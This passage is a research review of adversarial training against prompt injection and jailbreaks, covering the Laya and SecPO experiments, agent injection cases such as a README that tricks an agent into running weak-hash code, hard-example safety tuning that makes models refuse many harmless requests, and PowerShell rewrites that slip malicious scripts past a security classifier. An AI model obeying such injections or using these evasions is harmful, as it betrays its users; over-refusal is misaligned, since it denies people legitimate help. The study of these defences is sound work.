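The next table separates these results and adds the models trained on a single family. The changes are in percentage points relative to the control, with 95% intervals.

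| Attacks in the added rows | Held-out sentences | Held-out character tricks | Held-out boilerplate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control's success rate) | 34.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Orders | −30.0 [−32.7, −27.5] | −2.2 [−3.3, −1.0] | +0.4 [−1.4, +2.5] |
| Option names | −29.1 [−32.0, −26.5] | −1.0 [−2.2, +0.2] | +0.3 [−2.0, +2.6] |
| Character noise | −4.5 [−6.1, −3.0] | −3.7 [−5.0, −2.6] | +6.2 [+4.1, +8.4] |
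| Boilerplate | −15.8 [−17.7, −13.9] | −1.8 [−3.0, −0.6] | −7.7 [−10.0, −5.5] |
| All four | −30.0 [−32.8, −27.0] | −3.0 [−4.4, −1.8] | −7.4 [−9.7, −5.1] |

(The control's rates differ slightly from the figures above because each comparison uses only the items that both models answer correctly without an attack.)

Training on orders alone protected against held-out sentences as well as training on all four attack families did. It cut the success rate of orders by 22.1 points and that of held-out in-text attacks that promote an option by 21.9 points. This surprised Khan and P., who had predicted in writing that training on one family would give other families less than 40% of the benefit.

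The result also suggests that someone building a small training set may need to write very few attacks, as long as the model sees them in many different texts. The 761 rows of orders contain only five wordings, which a program pasted into hundreds of texts. Over four epochs, the model processed about 3,000 attacked rows, not far from the 4,000 presentations in Del Rosario's last round. But the result doesn't support repeating 30 fixed examples 133 times, because the text around each attack would never change.

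Training on more prompt injections does not always help. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* that it left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

### Which feature the model learned

Training on the boilerplate rows, which contain no orders and promote no option, gave about half the benefit against held-out sentences, 15.8 points out of 30. This makes it unlikely that Laya learned to recognise an order and ignore it. The model may have learned to give less weight to text that does not belong with the rest of the message, whatever its content.

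The other half seems to depend on the option's name. Training on bare names worked almost as well as training on full orders. Names had also misled the released model far more often than orders had. A casual mention of an option, with no order, moved it to the attacker's choice on 40.4% of items, compared with 5.2% for an order that named no option and 1.9% for an unrelated word. Khan and P conclude that the surface form, a sentence in the text that names an option, is what carries over from one family to another.

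Discounting every sentence that names an option can help a model resist many attacks, but the model might also discount a customer who truthfully writes that a ticket is about billing. Accuracy on unattacked items showed no clear loss after training on all four families, with a change of −1.9 points and an interval from −4.6 to +0.5. However, the attack catalogue has no condition that adds a truthful sentence of this kind, though one would be easy to write.

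The position of a sentence could also be part of the cue. In the examples Khan and P print, both the training and held-out sentences come after the original text. Li and colleagues had found that a defended chat model refused harmless questions simply because they came late in the prompt, and a larger study suggests that resistance can also depend on position.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights to classify texts, for instance as spam or legitimate email. A program then searched for short, mostly meaningless strings that changed a model's answer when added to the end of a text. Each round of training added 200 new attacked examples to a pool. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, when the pool held 1,000.

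Howe and colleagues then moved the attack string. When it was 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size reliably resisted the string when it was at the start, though the team tested that position with only one seed because it was expensive. Someone who writes 30 training injections and puts them all at the end risks the same result.

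Training on character tricks fails to transfer for a different reason. A human reader can't see an invisible character between two letters, but the model receives several odd fragments instead of a familiar word. With one placed after every character, the earlier fine-tune lost 72% of its right answers. Across 16 such edits, the losses were almost always larger when the text was split into more tokens (a rank correlation of 0.96). Training on a few kinds of edits doesn't restore the words that other kinds break up.

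Ordinary software works better than training for this problem. A program that applies clean-up rules, including normalising characters and removing invisible ones, cut the success rate of the held-out tricks against the earlier fine-tune from 34.9% to 1.5%. Khan and P wrote the program with the list of attack families in mind, so this result is a best case.

A second program, with rules based only on the four training families, cut orders and option names by 72% in relative terms, but held-out sentences by only 27%. Training therefore carried over to new wording much better than rules did.

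### An attacker with 34 strings

All these rates are averages over fixed attacks, and a real attacker needs only one that works. If each attack succeeded independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds would be:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of 34 attacks independently had a 5.3% chance of succeeding on an item, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 84%. Khan and P measured the actual figure by checking, for each item, whether any of their 34 held-out attacks that promote an option succeeded.

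| Model | One attack | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released Laya | 39.6% | 76.1% | 84.2% | 93.9% |
| Earlier fine-tune | 23.2% | 53.9% | 65.3% | 87.0% |
| Trained on orders | 5.2% | 15.4% | 26.4% | 57.1% |
| Trained on all four families | 5.3% | 15.0% | 26.2% | 57.9% |
| All four, plus character clean-up | 2.8% | 9.5% | 14.7% | 34.6% |

Training on all four families lowered the average success rate to about 5%, which makes the problem look nearly solved, but an attacker with 34 attempts would still have succeeded on 58% of items. Against the released model, the same attacker would have succeeded on 94%. If the attacks succeeded independently of one another, the rate after training would have been 84%. It was lower because the attacks tend to work on the same items.

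The 58% is too high for some attackers and too low for others. Eight of the 34 attacks change the option list or the descriptions, which someone who can only write a support ticket could not do. But all 34 are fixed, handwritten templates, and Khan and P did not test an attacker who searches for new wording against the trained model. Howe and colleagues did, and found that attack success rose smoothly with the computing power spent on the search. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker gained ground at every model size, although the gap was smaller for larger models.

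The Laya results have other limits. Language models wrote the test items and their labels, and the same two people wrote the training attacks and the held-out ones. Each adversarially trained model was trained with only one seed. The other seed changed the earlier fine-tune little, so seed variation is unlikely to explain a 30-point effect, but it could explain changes of one or two points. Laya also only chooses among options, so the study doesn't directly test models that write answers or use tools.

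### Harder attacks for models that write

In Howe and colleagues' experiments, training on random strings did little to help larger models resist optimised ones. It helped small models somewhat, cutting the success rate of optimised strings from above 95% to below 75%. Training on optimised strings, by contrast, protected models of every size against a weaker search method. This is some of the clearest evidence that the difficulty of training attacks matters, although the strings were mostly gibberish and the models only classified text.

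Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, found something similar in models that generate text. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a close relative of Del Rosario's starting model, and the larger Qwen3.6-27B. Each of their 19,157 training examples contains a user's request, untrusted data with an injection in it, a good answer that follows the request, and a bad answer that follows the injection.

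They made the injections hard in four steps:

1. They take a request from an unrelated example and plant it in the data.
2. A language model proposes eight versions of the injection.
3. The model in training answers each one, and another language model scores how far it obeyed.
4. The best version goes into the next round, for 30 rounds in all.

That makes 240 attempts per example, or about 4.6 million for the whole set. For Llama, the work took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors. Chen and colleagues then reused the finished injections to train Qwen, without another search.

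They also changed the loss. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one but holds the model close to the original. On attacked inputs, the original is exactly what a developer wants to get away from. SecPO therefore compares the new model's behaviour on the attacked input with the original's behaviour on the clean one:

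loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good | attacked) / p₀(good | clean)) − log(p(bad | attacked) / p₀(bad | clean))])

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the original model, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In DPO, "attacked" appears in all four places. Both losses push the weights in the same direction for a given example, but SecPO pushes harder than DPO on hard examples, where the injection had strongly swayed the original model.

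Chen and colleagues tested the models with three attack programs that were not used in training. Two make up to 800 attempts to find an injection that works. The third is a language model trained to attack the model under test, and it gets ten attempts. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded on 1,024 new examples.

| Model and training | Genetic search | Tree search | Trained attacker |
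|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no defence | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Llama, simple injections, DPO | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama, optimised injections, DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Llama, optimised injections, SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, no defence | 100% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Qwen, simple injections, DPO | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen, optimised injections, DPO | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
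| Qwen, optimised injections, SecPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

The rows for simple injections are for Meta-SecAlign, until then the strongest published defence of this kind. On Llama, at least one of six fixed injection templates worked on only 1.8% of examples. Genetic search raised the success rate to 89.1%, an even wider gap than Khan and P found between one attack and the best of 34.

Switching from simple to optimised injections under DPO keeps the number of examples and the loss function the same, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of difficulty. On Llama, the switch cut the success rate of genetic search by about two thirds. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different training method, again changing only the injections, and the success rate of genetic search fell from 86.7% to 34.4%.

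However, not every kind of hard example helps. The researchers also tried a search that needed less computation. It adjusted the model's internal representation of the injection instead of its words, and produced attacks that no attacker could have sent as text. None of the six versions they trained on did better than simple written injections, and some damaged the model's general abilities.

None of this shows that 30 hard injections would work. The Llama run updated the weights about 75 times, averaging each update over 256 different examples, while Del Rosario's last round made 500 updates, apparently from the same 30 examples. A person writing attacks by hand also can't try 240 versions of each. But Chen and colleagues have released their optimised injections, so a developer can start from those instead of writing a few dozen.

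### Transfer to agents and images

The 19,157 training examples contain no records of agents performing tasks, yet the trained Qwen model resisted injections in agent tasks too. On AgentDojo, a test in which agents use tools such as email and calendars, genetic search with 800 attempts succeeded against the trained model on 7 of 80 task pairs (8.8%, with a 95% interval of 3.6% to 17.2%), compared with 63 of 80 against Meta-SecAlign. On 1,838 cases from DTaP, a benchmark of longer tasks in 12 domains, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time against the trained model, compared with 45.9% against Meta-SecAlign and 50.8% against the undefended model.

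Resistance carried over to images, although all the training injections were text. Another attack program writes instructions on a picture and refines them over up to 1,600 attempts. It succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and the undefended model, depending on the attacker's goal, and never against the SecPO model. Accuracy on questions about unattacked document images barely changed, at 95.2% compared with 96.0%.

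This is much broader transfer than small code detectors showed after training on rewritten programs, or than Laya showed on character tricks. The prompt format probably explains part of it. Chen and colleagues put all untrusted content in a separate message type and assume that an attacker cannot forge its markers. The model can therefore learn a single rule, never to obey anything in that type of message, which covers web pages as well as emails. Laya had no such marker because it received the planted sentence and the genuine message as one text.

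Meta-SecAlign also has the marker and still failed against most adaptive attacks, so the marker is not enough by itself. The model apparently also needed injections strong enough to make it break the rule during training. The method also doesn't help where software can't tell which content to trust, or where the user is the attacker.

Chen and colleagues examined the attacks that still worked, 7 on AgentDojo and 140 on DTaP. Many presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one case, a user asked an agent to repair a Python installation, and the project's README file contained a claim that the tests would pass only if the agent first wrote and ran code that used MD5, a hash function too weak for security purposes. The agent did so and made the repair. In 75 of the 140 DTaP cases, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, which would make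 the attack harder to notice.

The training data may be part of the cause, because its injections were originally requests from unrelated examples. Attacks succeeded in 12.3% of the 481 DTaP cases where the injection was closely related to the user's task, about twice the rate in the other cases. Training on injections that look like part of the task might narrow that gap, but it could also teach an agent to ignore genuine setup instructions in a README.

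## Hardest examples against random ones, and the rise in refusals

Chen and colleagues made their training injections harder by rewriting each one up to 240 times. A developer who already has a large collection of attacks could, with less work, find the ones that most often fool the model and train on those. This is worth doing only if those attacks teach the model more than a random selection would. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, compared training on the hardest attacks with training on random ones in two Meta chat models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B.

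### Scoring a prompt by how often it works

They started with 5,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, a collection that Jiang (2024) introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale*. For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers from the model they were about to train, and three classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. The score is a simple share:

harmful rate = answers judged harmful ÷ 64

Only prompts with a harmful-answer rate above 0 and below 1 are usable. The model has little to learn from a prompt that never produced a harmful answer. A prompt that always produced one has no safe answer to train on, because the training answer must be one of the model's own answers to the same prompt. On the 8B model, 2,607 prompts never produced a harmful answer and 5 always did, which left 2,388 usable prompts. On the 3B model, 2,488 were usable.

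Gupta and colleagues then built five training sets:

- the hardest half of the usable prompts, hardest first
- a random half of the usable prompts
- the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, as a matched control
- the hardest half, alternating with harmless look-alikes
- the random half, alternating with the same look-alikes

A harmless look-alike is written like a jailbreak, for instance as a role-play scene, but contains no harmful request. WildJailbreak also includes a set of these.

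For the 8B model, each half contained 1,194 prompts, about 40 times as many as Del Rosario's 30. The model trained on each prompt once, in batches of 10, for about 120 updates.

### Fewer successful attacks and many more refusals

The table shows results on new attacks and look-alikes from WildJailbreak, and on plain harmless prompts from another collection, WildGuardMix.

| Training prompts | 8B: attacks that worked | 8B: look-alikes refused | 8B: plain prompts refused | 3B: attacks that worked | 3B: look-alikes refused | 3B: plain prompts refused |
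|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary (control) | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

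Training on attacks alone cut their success rate to between 1% and 3%. But the same models refused most of the harmless look-alikes, which a developer who measured only attack success would have missed. Across the look-alikes and a second set from WildGuardMix, the refusal rate rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. The models also refused a third to a half of the plain harmless prompts, which did not resemble jailbreaks.

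The attacks in the training data caused most of the rise in refusals. Training on them raised refusals of look-alikes by 54 to 77 points, compared with 3 to 10 points in the control, which used ordinary prompts.

The control also makes the safety gain from the adversarial data look smaller on the 3B model. Ordinary prompts alone cut the success rate of attacks from 20.1% to 11.8%, more than 40% of the 19-point improvement that the hardest half produced. On the 8B model, ordinary prompts slightly raised the rate. It is unclear why the two models differ.

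### Why harmless requests get refused

A model trained only on attacks and safe answers picks up surface cues. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally.

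The model was a version of Llama 3 8B that someone had altered to remove its refusals. Before training, it refused 4% of the stripped requests. After training only on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all of the stripped requests and 96% of loose paraphrases that dropped several of the original details. Adding ordinary instructions to the training helped less than one might expect, since the model still refused 71% of the stripped requests even when these instructions carried 80% of the weight in the loss.

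Security work often involves wording like this. Borges, Price and Levinson (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 real examples from a student competition in which teams defend computer networks. Frontier models refused defenders' requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system (making it more resistant to attack). The models were more likely to refuse when defenders said they had authorisation.

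Those models had only their developers' own safety training. Adding attack examples to that training could make a security assistant worse at the work its users most need. This may have happened with Del Rosario's V4, which refused administrative tasks, though his added examples were not attack inputs.

### Pairing each attack with a harmless look-alike

When Gupta and colleagues added one look-alike for every attack, refusals of look-alikes fell to 30–51% on the 8B model and 52–72% on the 3B model. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 2 to 6 percentage points more often than after training on attacks alone. That seems a good trade-off for most uses, although both models still refused more look-alikes than before any training.

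The best result came from the 8B model trained on the random half with look-alikes. It refused 30.0% of WildJailbreak's look-alikes, about the same as a control trained on the same total number of ordinary prompts (30.5%). However, the look-alikes in its training data also came from WildJailbreak. The improvement carried over only partly to look-alikes from WildGuardMix, of which the model refused 39.8%, compared with 24.2% for the control.

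The safety gain on the 8B model carried over even less. Attacks from WildGuardMix worked 3.2% of the time on the untuned model, 2.9% after training on the hardest half with look-alikes, and 4.4% after training on the random half with look-alikes. Gupta and colleagues write that results on all three of their safety tests stayed well below the untuned model's, which is wrong for the 8B model on WildGuardMix. On the 3B model, the rate fell from 6.5% to 1.8% with the hardest half and 3.8% with the random half.

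Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling signals from noise, has a measure that helps to separate better recognition of attacks from a lower threshold for refusing:

d′ = z(share of attacks that fail) − z(share of look-alikes refused)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Under the usual assumptions, d′ stays the same when only the model's threshold moves and rises when the model gets better at telling the two groups apart. The WildJailbreak results give these values:

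| Training prompts | d′, 8B | d′, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary (control) | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Hardest half | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Random half | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Random half and look-alikes | 1.9 | 1.4 |

None of the models trained on attacks distinguished attacks from look-alikes better than the untuned model did. Training on attacks alone made them much worse at it, and adding look-alikes recovered some of the loss, or nearly all of it in one case. The measure is rough, because a model can also defeat an attack by giving a harmless answer instead of refusing. But the untuned models also did better than both mixed versions on WildGuardMix. Most of the drop in successful attacks therefore seems to come from a lower threshold for refusing.

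Xue and colleagues tested a similar remedy with far fewer examples. They paired their harmful requests with either about 22,000 ordinary instructions or 248 of the stripped requests, each with a helpful answer.

| Altered Llama 3 8B | Before training | With 22,000 ordinary instructions | With 248 stripped requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database-query tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
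| Difficult harmless requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The comparison starts from an extreme case, a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as apologies, a method that can miscount them. Even so, the 248 stripped requests prevented many more refusals than about 90 times as many ordinary ones.

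The look-alikes had to stay close to the harmful requests. When Xue and colleagues used loose paraphrases of the stripped requests instead, refusals of general chat prompts rose from 21% to 60%, while the share of harmful requests answered fell from 8.0% to 4.2%. Someone writing a few dozen attack examples could do the same by copying each attack and changing only what makes it harmful. Whether 15 such pairs would be enough is untested, since 248 examples is eight times the size of Del Rosario's whole set.

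### The hardest half against a random half

Choosing the hardest prompts made little difference when Gupta and colleagues trained on attacks alone. Training on the hardest prompts instead of a random half lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks by 1.0 point on the 8B model and raised it by 0.2 points on the 3B model. Both selections brought the rate close to zero, leaving little room to improve.

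With harmless look-alikes added, training on the hardest half of the examples stopped more attacks than training on random ones, by 2.8 points on the 8B model and 3.4 on the 3B model. This removed 35% and 50% of the remaining successful attacks. But the models also refused 11 to 19 points more of the harmless look-alikes. Out of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 look-alikes from WildJailbreak, the 8B model trained on the hardest half would stop 28 more attacks and refuse 190 more harmless requests.

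Gupta and colleagues describe this as a shift in the trade-off towards safety. They suggest that the random half, which includes easier prompts, teaches a finer distinction. The d′ values are consistent with this, since the random half did slightly better on the 8B model and equally well on the 3B model. Ming and colleagues similarly found that adding easier rows to the hard ones reduced false alarms in Sangfor's guard.

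The three-point gap probably isn't due to which attacks were in the test. *Command-V* (2025) says the WildJailbreak test has 2,000 attacks, which puts the margin of error on the 2.8-point gap at about 1.5 points. Chance in training is a bigger worry, because Gupta and colleagues trained each version with only one seed. Their 3B control went from 11.8% to 15.7% between two points in the same run, while training only on harmless data. In *Command-V*, a safety adapter for the same 3B model changed even more, from 5.7% partway through training to 12.2% at the end. The gap has the same direction and nearly the same size on both models, which is some evidence that it isn't chance, but results from a few more seeds would be stronger evidence.

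On the other hand, the experiment may understate the effect of difficulty, because the two halves were not very different. A random half shares about half of its prompts with the hardest half. Judging by the distribution of scores on the 8B model, prompts in the hardest half worked about 38% of the time on average, and those in a random half about 21%. Both halves excluded the 2,607 prompts that never worked, so a random draw from all 5,000 jailbreaks would have been easier still, but the experiment didn't test one.

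### Comparisons with a hundred examples or fewer

Gupta and colleagues saved a copy of each model after every 50 prompts but published results only for the halfway point. The first copy of the model trained on the hardest half would be interesting, because all 50 of its prompts had worked at least 80% of the time. But it would have had only five updates, at a learning rate still rising from zero, which is very different from training a model on 30 examples 133 times.

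In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with small numbers of safety examples, from 50 to 1,000. They either drew the safety examples at random or used only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over the kinds of harm. They repeated the random draw ten times at each size. The table shows the success rate of attacks, which was about 58% with no safety examples.

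| Safety examples | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% ± 2.5 | 46.9% ± 1.6 |
| 100 | 38.7% ± 3.3 | 31.4% ± 4.1 |
| 150 | 27.4% ± 3.7 | 20.4% ± 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.1% ± 0.9 | 6.3% ± 0.7 |

At 50 examples, careful selection improved the result by about 4 points, while adding another 50 random examples improved it by 12. The selected examples were also not chosen for difficulty. As the number of examples grew, models refused more harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

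*DataRx* comes closer to testing difficulty at this scale. It mixes 70 to 100 safety examples into sets of about 7,000 to 10,000 task examples, such as maths problems. It scores each safety example by comparing the example's refusal with the model's current answer to the same harmful request. The score is high when the model would have helped. The comparison uses the model's internal activity, so the score is a graded measure of how far the model falls short.

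To see whether the model's own failures matter, the developers compared the top 100 examples on this score with the top 100 ranked only by how clear the refusal was. Using the model's own answers to choose examples lowered the average success rate of attacks in all six combinations of model and data source. The rate fell from 3.4% to 0.7% for Llama 3 8B with one source, and from 45.4% to 40.2% for Mistral 7B with the other. This is the best evidence that difficulty matters in sets of about a hundred examples.

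The advantage over random selection is less certain, because *DataRx* reports two different results for what appears to be the same comparison. With safety examples from a collection called Aegis, one table gives Llama 3 8B an attack success rate of 7.5% for random selection and 4.3% for the paper's method. Another gives 6.5% and 5.5%, so the advantage is either about three points or one.

With examples from BeaverTails the gap is large, 59.2% against 13.7%, but much of it is probably because the developers' method picks only refusals, while the random draw could include answers that comply with harmful requests. Adding the random examples made the model less safe than adding no safety examples, which gave 20.2%. As in the other experiments, refusals of harmless requests generally rose as safety improved.

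*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) makes a larger claim for selection. It reports that training on 700 selected examples made reasoning models about as safe as training on all 40,000 from WildJailbreak. It also compared the selection with two other filters, which kept 5,616 and 21,566 examples, but not with a random 700. The result therefore shows that most of the 40,000 were unnecessary, but not that the selection mattered.

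### Examples that are too hard

In *Smart Cuts*, Lan, Menzies and Xu (2025) found that the hardest training examples hurt performance on a security task. They trained CodeBERT to detect vulnerable functions and recorded, after each pass over the data, the probability it gave to the correct label. They called a function hard to learn if this probability stayed low throughout training. Removing 207 such functions, roughly 2% of the training set, raised the F1 score from 0.485 to 0.588.

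Removing 207 random functions also raised it, to 0.536. Losing 2% of the data at random shouldn't help, so chance alone may shift the score by several points. Lan and colleagues also tried eight cut-offs and reported the best, which inflates the result.

Their explanation is still plausible. Of the 207 functions, 79% were labelled "not vulnerable", although the training set was balanced. Datasets of this kind label a function "not vulnerable" if nobody has reported a problem with it, so some of these functions may contain undiscovered vulnerabilities. In those cases, the model would be right and training would push it towards the wrong answer.

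Gupta and colleagues avoid part of this problem by dropping prompts that always work, though they had only five to drop on the 8B model. Ye and colleagues, whose labels were not in doubt, also found that very hard examples worked less well. A developer choosing a few dozen hard examples would therefore do well to sample several answers to each, keep the examples the model sometimes gets right, and check the labels of the rest by hand, which would take an afternoon for 30 examples.

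## A security-tuned script classifier that misses rewritten commands

An ordinary test set only shows how a trained model handles ordinary material, however carefully the developer chose a few dozen hard examples for training. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) found that Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, the model Del Rosario started from, made no mistakes on ordinary scripts but missed some malicious ones after small changes to their text.

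Fetterman works for Cisco, the model's developer. He gave the model scripts in PowerShell, a language for automating work on Windows computers, and asked whether each was malicious or benign. Administrators and attackers use many of the same commands to download files and run code, so a suspicious command doesn't prove that a script is malicious. For comparison, he gave the same scripts to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

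He used 74 pairs of scripts, each with one malicious and one harmless script containing the same suspicious command. Foundation-Sec classified all 148 scripts correctly. Llama scored 95.3% because it wrongly flagged seven harmless scripts as malicious.

The perfect score may partly reflect how Fetterman chose the scripts. For his main experiments, he started with 380 pairs and dropped 87 because at least one script in each had been misclassified. The 74 pairs appear to be a subset of the remaining 293. If he dropped pairs based on Foundation-Sec's answers, the model was very likely to score close to 100%.

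This model's security training was broad, and Cisco notes in a blog post on the study that none of it was specifically for classifying PowerShell. The model was also not trained on a small set of adversarial examples. The case can therefore show how a narrow gain arises and stays hidden, but not what training on 30 adversarial examples would do.

### Nineteen misses in 153 rewritten scripts

Fetterman took malicious scripts that the model had classified correctly and rewrote them without changing their behaviour, much as Risse and Böhme did with C functions. He checked that each new version was valid PowerShell and kept the same web addresses, file paths and arguments. He used these attack inputs only for testing.

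The table shows how many Foundation-Sec then labelled benign. Invoke-WebRequest fetches something from the web, Invoke-Expression runs text as code, and DownloadString fetches text.

| Kind of rewrite | Command | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in short name | Invoke-WebRequest | 4 of 4 |
| Name assembled while the script runs | Invoke-Expression | 4 of 4 |
| Mixed upper and lower case | Invoke-Expression | 4 of 4 |
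| Changed letter case | Short name of Invoke-Expression | 4 of 4 |
| All lower case | Invoke-Expression | 1 of 4 |
| Indirect call | DownloadString | 2 of 6 |
| All other rewrites | Various | 0 of 127 |

Llama missed none of the 153. The failures on commands with changed letter case are the oddest, because PowerShell ignores case in command names and a human reader would recognise the command at once.

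The groups are so small that even with four misses in four tries, the true miss rate could be as low as 40% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). Fetterman treats the results as leads for further testing, not as estimates of how often such attacks would work.

All 153 scripts are malicious, so a program that always answered "malicious" would also have missed none. Llama doesn't always answer "malicious", since it cleared most of the harmless scripts in the 74 pairs, but it leans further that way than Foundation-Sec. Fetterman measures this lean with a margin, the model's raw score for "malicious" minus its raw score for "benign". On malicious scripts, the average margin was 8.15 for Llama and 3.75 for Foundation-Sec. At those averages, a rewrite that lowered both margins by 5 would change only Foundation-Sec's answer to "benign".

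Llama's robustness may therefore come partly from the same tendency to flag scripts that causes its false alarms. Testing this would require rewriting harmless scripts too and counting how many each model flags. But a lower margin can't easily explain why Foundation-Sec missed every script in four groups and none of the 127 in the last row, so something about those commands must also matter.

### How the model reaches its verdict

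To find out what, Fetterman examined the model's internal activity. In simplified form, his account of an ordinary malicious script has four steps:

1. Each of the model's 32 layers contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to a running total, a long list of numbers that passes from layer to layer.
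2. An attention head in the first layer responds to suspicious commands.
3. A few heads in layer 12 (counting from 0) gather the evidence that the script is malicious.
4. The feed-forward blocks add their own contributions, and the total that enters layer 13 already points towards a verdict.

He tested this account on the 293 pairs with two interventions. In path patching, he copied the output of chosen heads from the model's run on one script into its run on the paired script. Overwriting the path from the first-layer head to three heads in layer 12 cut the average malicious margin by 77%, from 4.71 to 1.10. Overwriting four heads in layer 12 cut it to 0.89. Each overwrite changed the verdict in 87 of the 293 pairs.

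The other intervention, head ablation, disabled the heads instead of overwriting them. Disabling the four heads in layer 12 lowered the margin by 1.9, and disabling a fifth as well lowered it by 2.2. The model has 1,024 attention heads, so a very small part of it has a large effect on the verdict.

Fetterman reports that patching lowers the malicious margin, which shows that the verdict depends on these heads. That is weaker than the claim he presents patching as testing, that these heads are enough to make a harmless script look malicious.

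The averages also combine commands that patching affected differently. Half of the pairs involve DownloadFile, the command on which patching had the largest effect. For Invoke-WebRequest and Invoke-Expression, patching the first route lowered the margin by less than 2 but changed about half of the verdicts. The margins for these scripts were therefore probably smaller to begin with, which would make the scripts easier to disguise.

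Llama relies on the same first-layer head and also gathers evidence in layer 12, though across more heads. Fetterman concludes that Foundation-Sec inherited its detection route from Llama and that security training changed how the model uses it.

When Foundation-Sec missed a rewritten script, its attention heads still responded to the malicious content, but the feed-forward blocks before layer 13 outweighed them and moved the total to the "benign" side. In Llama, the total stayed on the malicious side for the same scripts. Fetterman argues that security training gave the usual full command names a special meaning, which helps with ordinary scripts but causes errors when the name changes. This part of the work is based on a handful of missed scripts, and he has not traced the reversal to any single block.

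The two chat models were both trained from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, so they presumably inherited their shared heads from that base rather than from Llama's chat model. The differences between them could come from Cisco's security text or from either company's chat training. A matched control would be the Llama base model with Cisco's chat training but without the security text.

### Two warning signs from ordinary scripts

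Fetterman proposes two checks that a developer can run before writing any disguised scripts. Both compare a fine-tuned model with a related untuned model and give a result for each command rather than each script.

The first check looks for drift in the model's internal activity. It uses a linear probe, a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in the running total that enters layer 13:

predicted contribution = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

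Here h₁ to h₄₀₉₆ are the numbers in the total. The developer fits the weights w and the constant b so that the sum predicts how much an attention head contributes to the verdict. Fetterman fitted one probe for each of the four main heads, using Llama's activity on 206 malicious scripts. A developer would then run both models on the same ordinary scripts, apply the probes and compare the averages for each command. A large gap means fine-tuning has changed how the model represents scripts with that command.

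On scripts not used to fit the probes, their predictions correlated at 0.80 to 0.87 with the heads' actual contributions in Llama. They were much worse at predicting how strongly Foundation-Sec's verdicts depended on those heads, with a correlation of 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation. Averaging over many scripts should reduce this noise. But Fetterman doesn't report the drift for each command, so it is unclear whether this check would have pointed to the commands that later caused misses.

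The second check removes the command word from a malicious script and measures what happens to the margin:

change = margin without the word − margin with the word

Fetterman leaves the script unchanged and replaces the word's internal representation with the average representation of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. If the margin falls, the word was pushing the model toward classifying the script as malicious, and if it rises, the word was pushing the model away from that classification. The warning sign is a word that pushes the untuned model toward "malicious" but the fine-tuned model away from it.

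Invoke-WebRequest was the only command whose removal clearly affected the two models in opposite ways, lowering Llama's margin by 1.60 and raising Foundation-Sec's by 1.13. Foundation-Sec also missed all four scripts in which a short name replaced this command, so the removal test, which used only ordinary scripts, had pointed to a real weakness.

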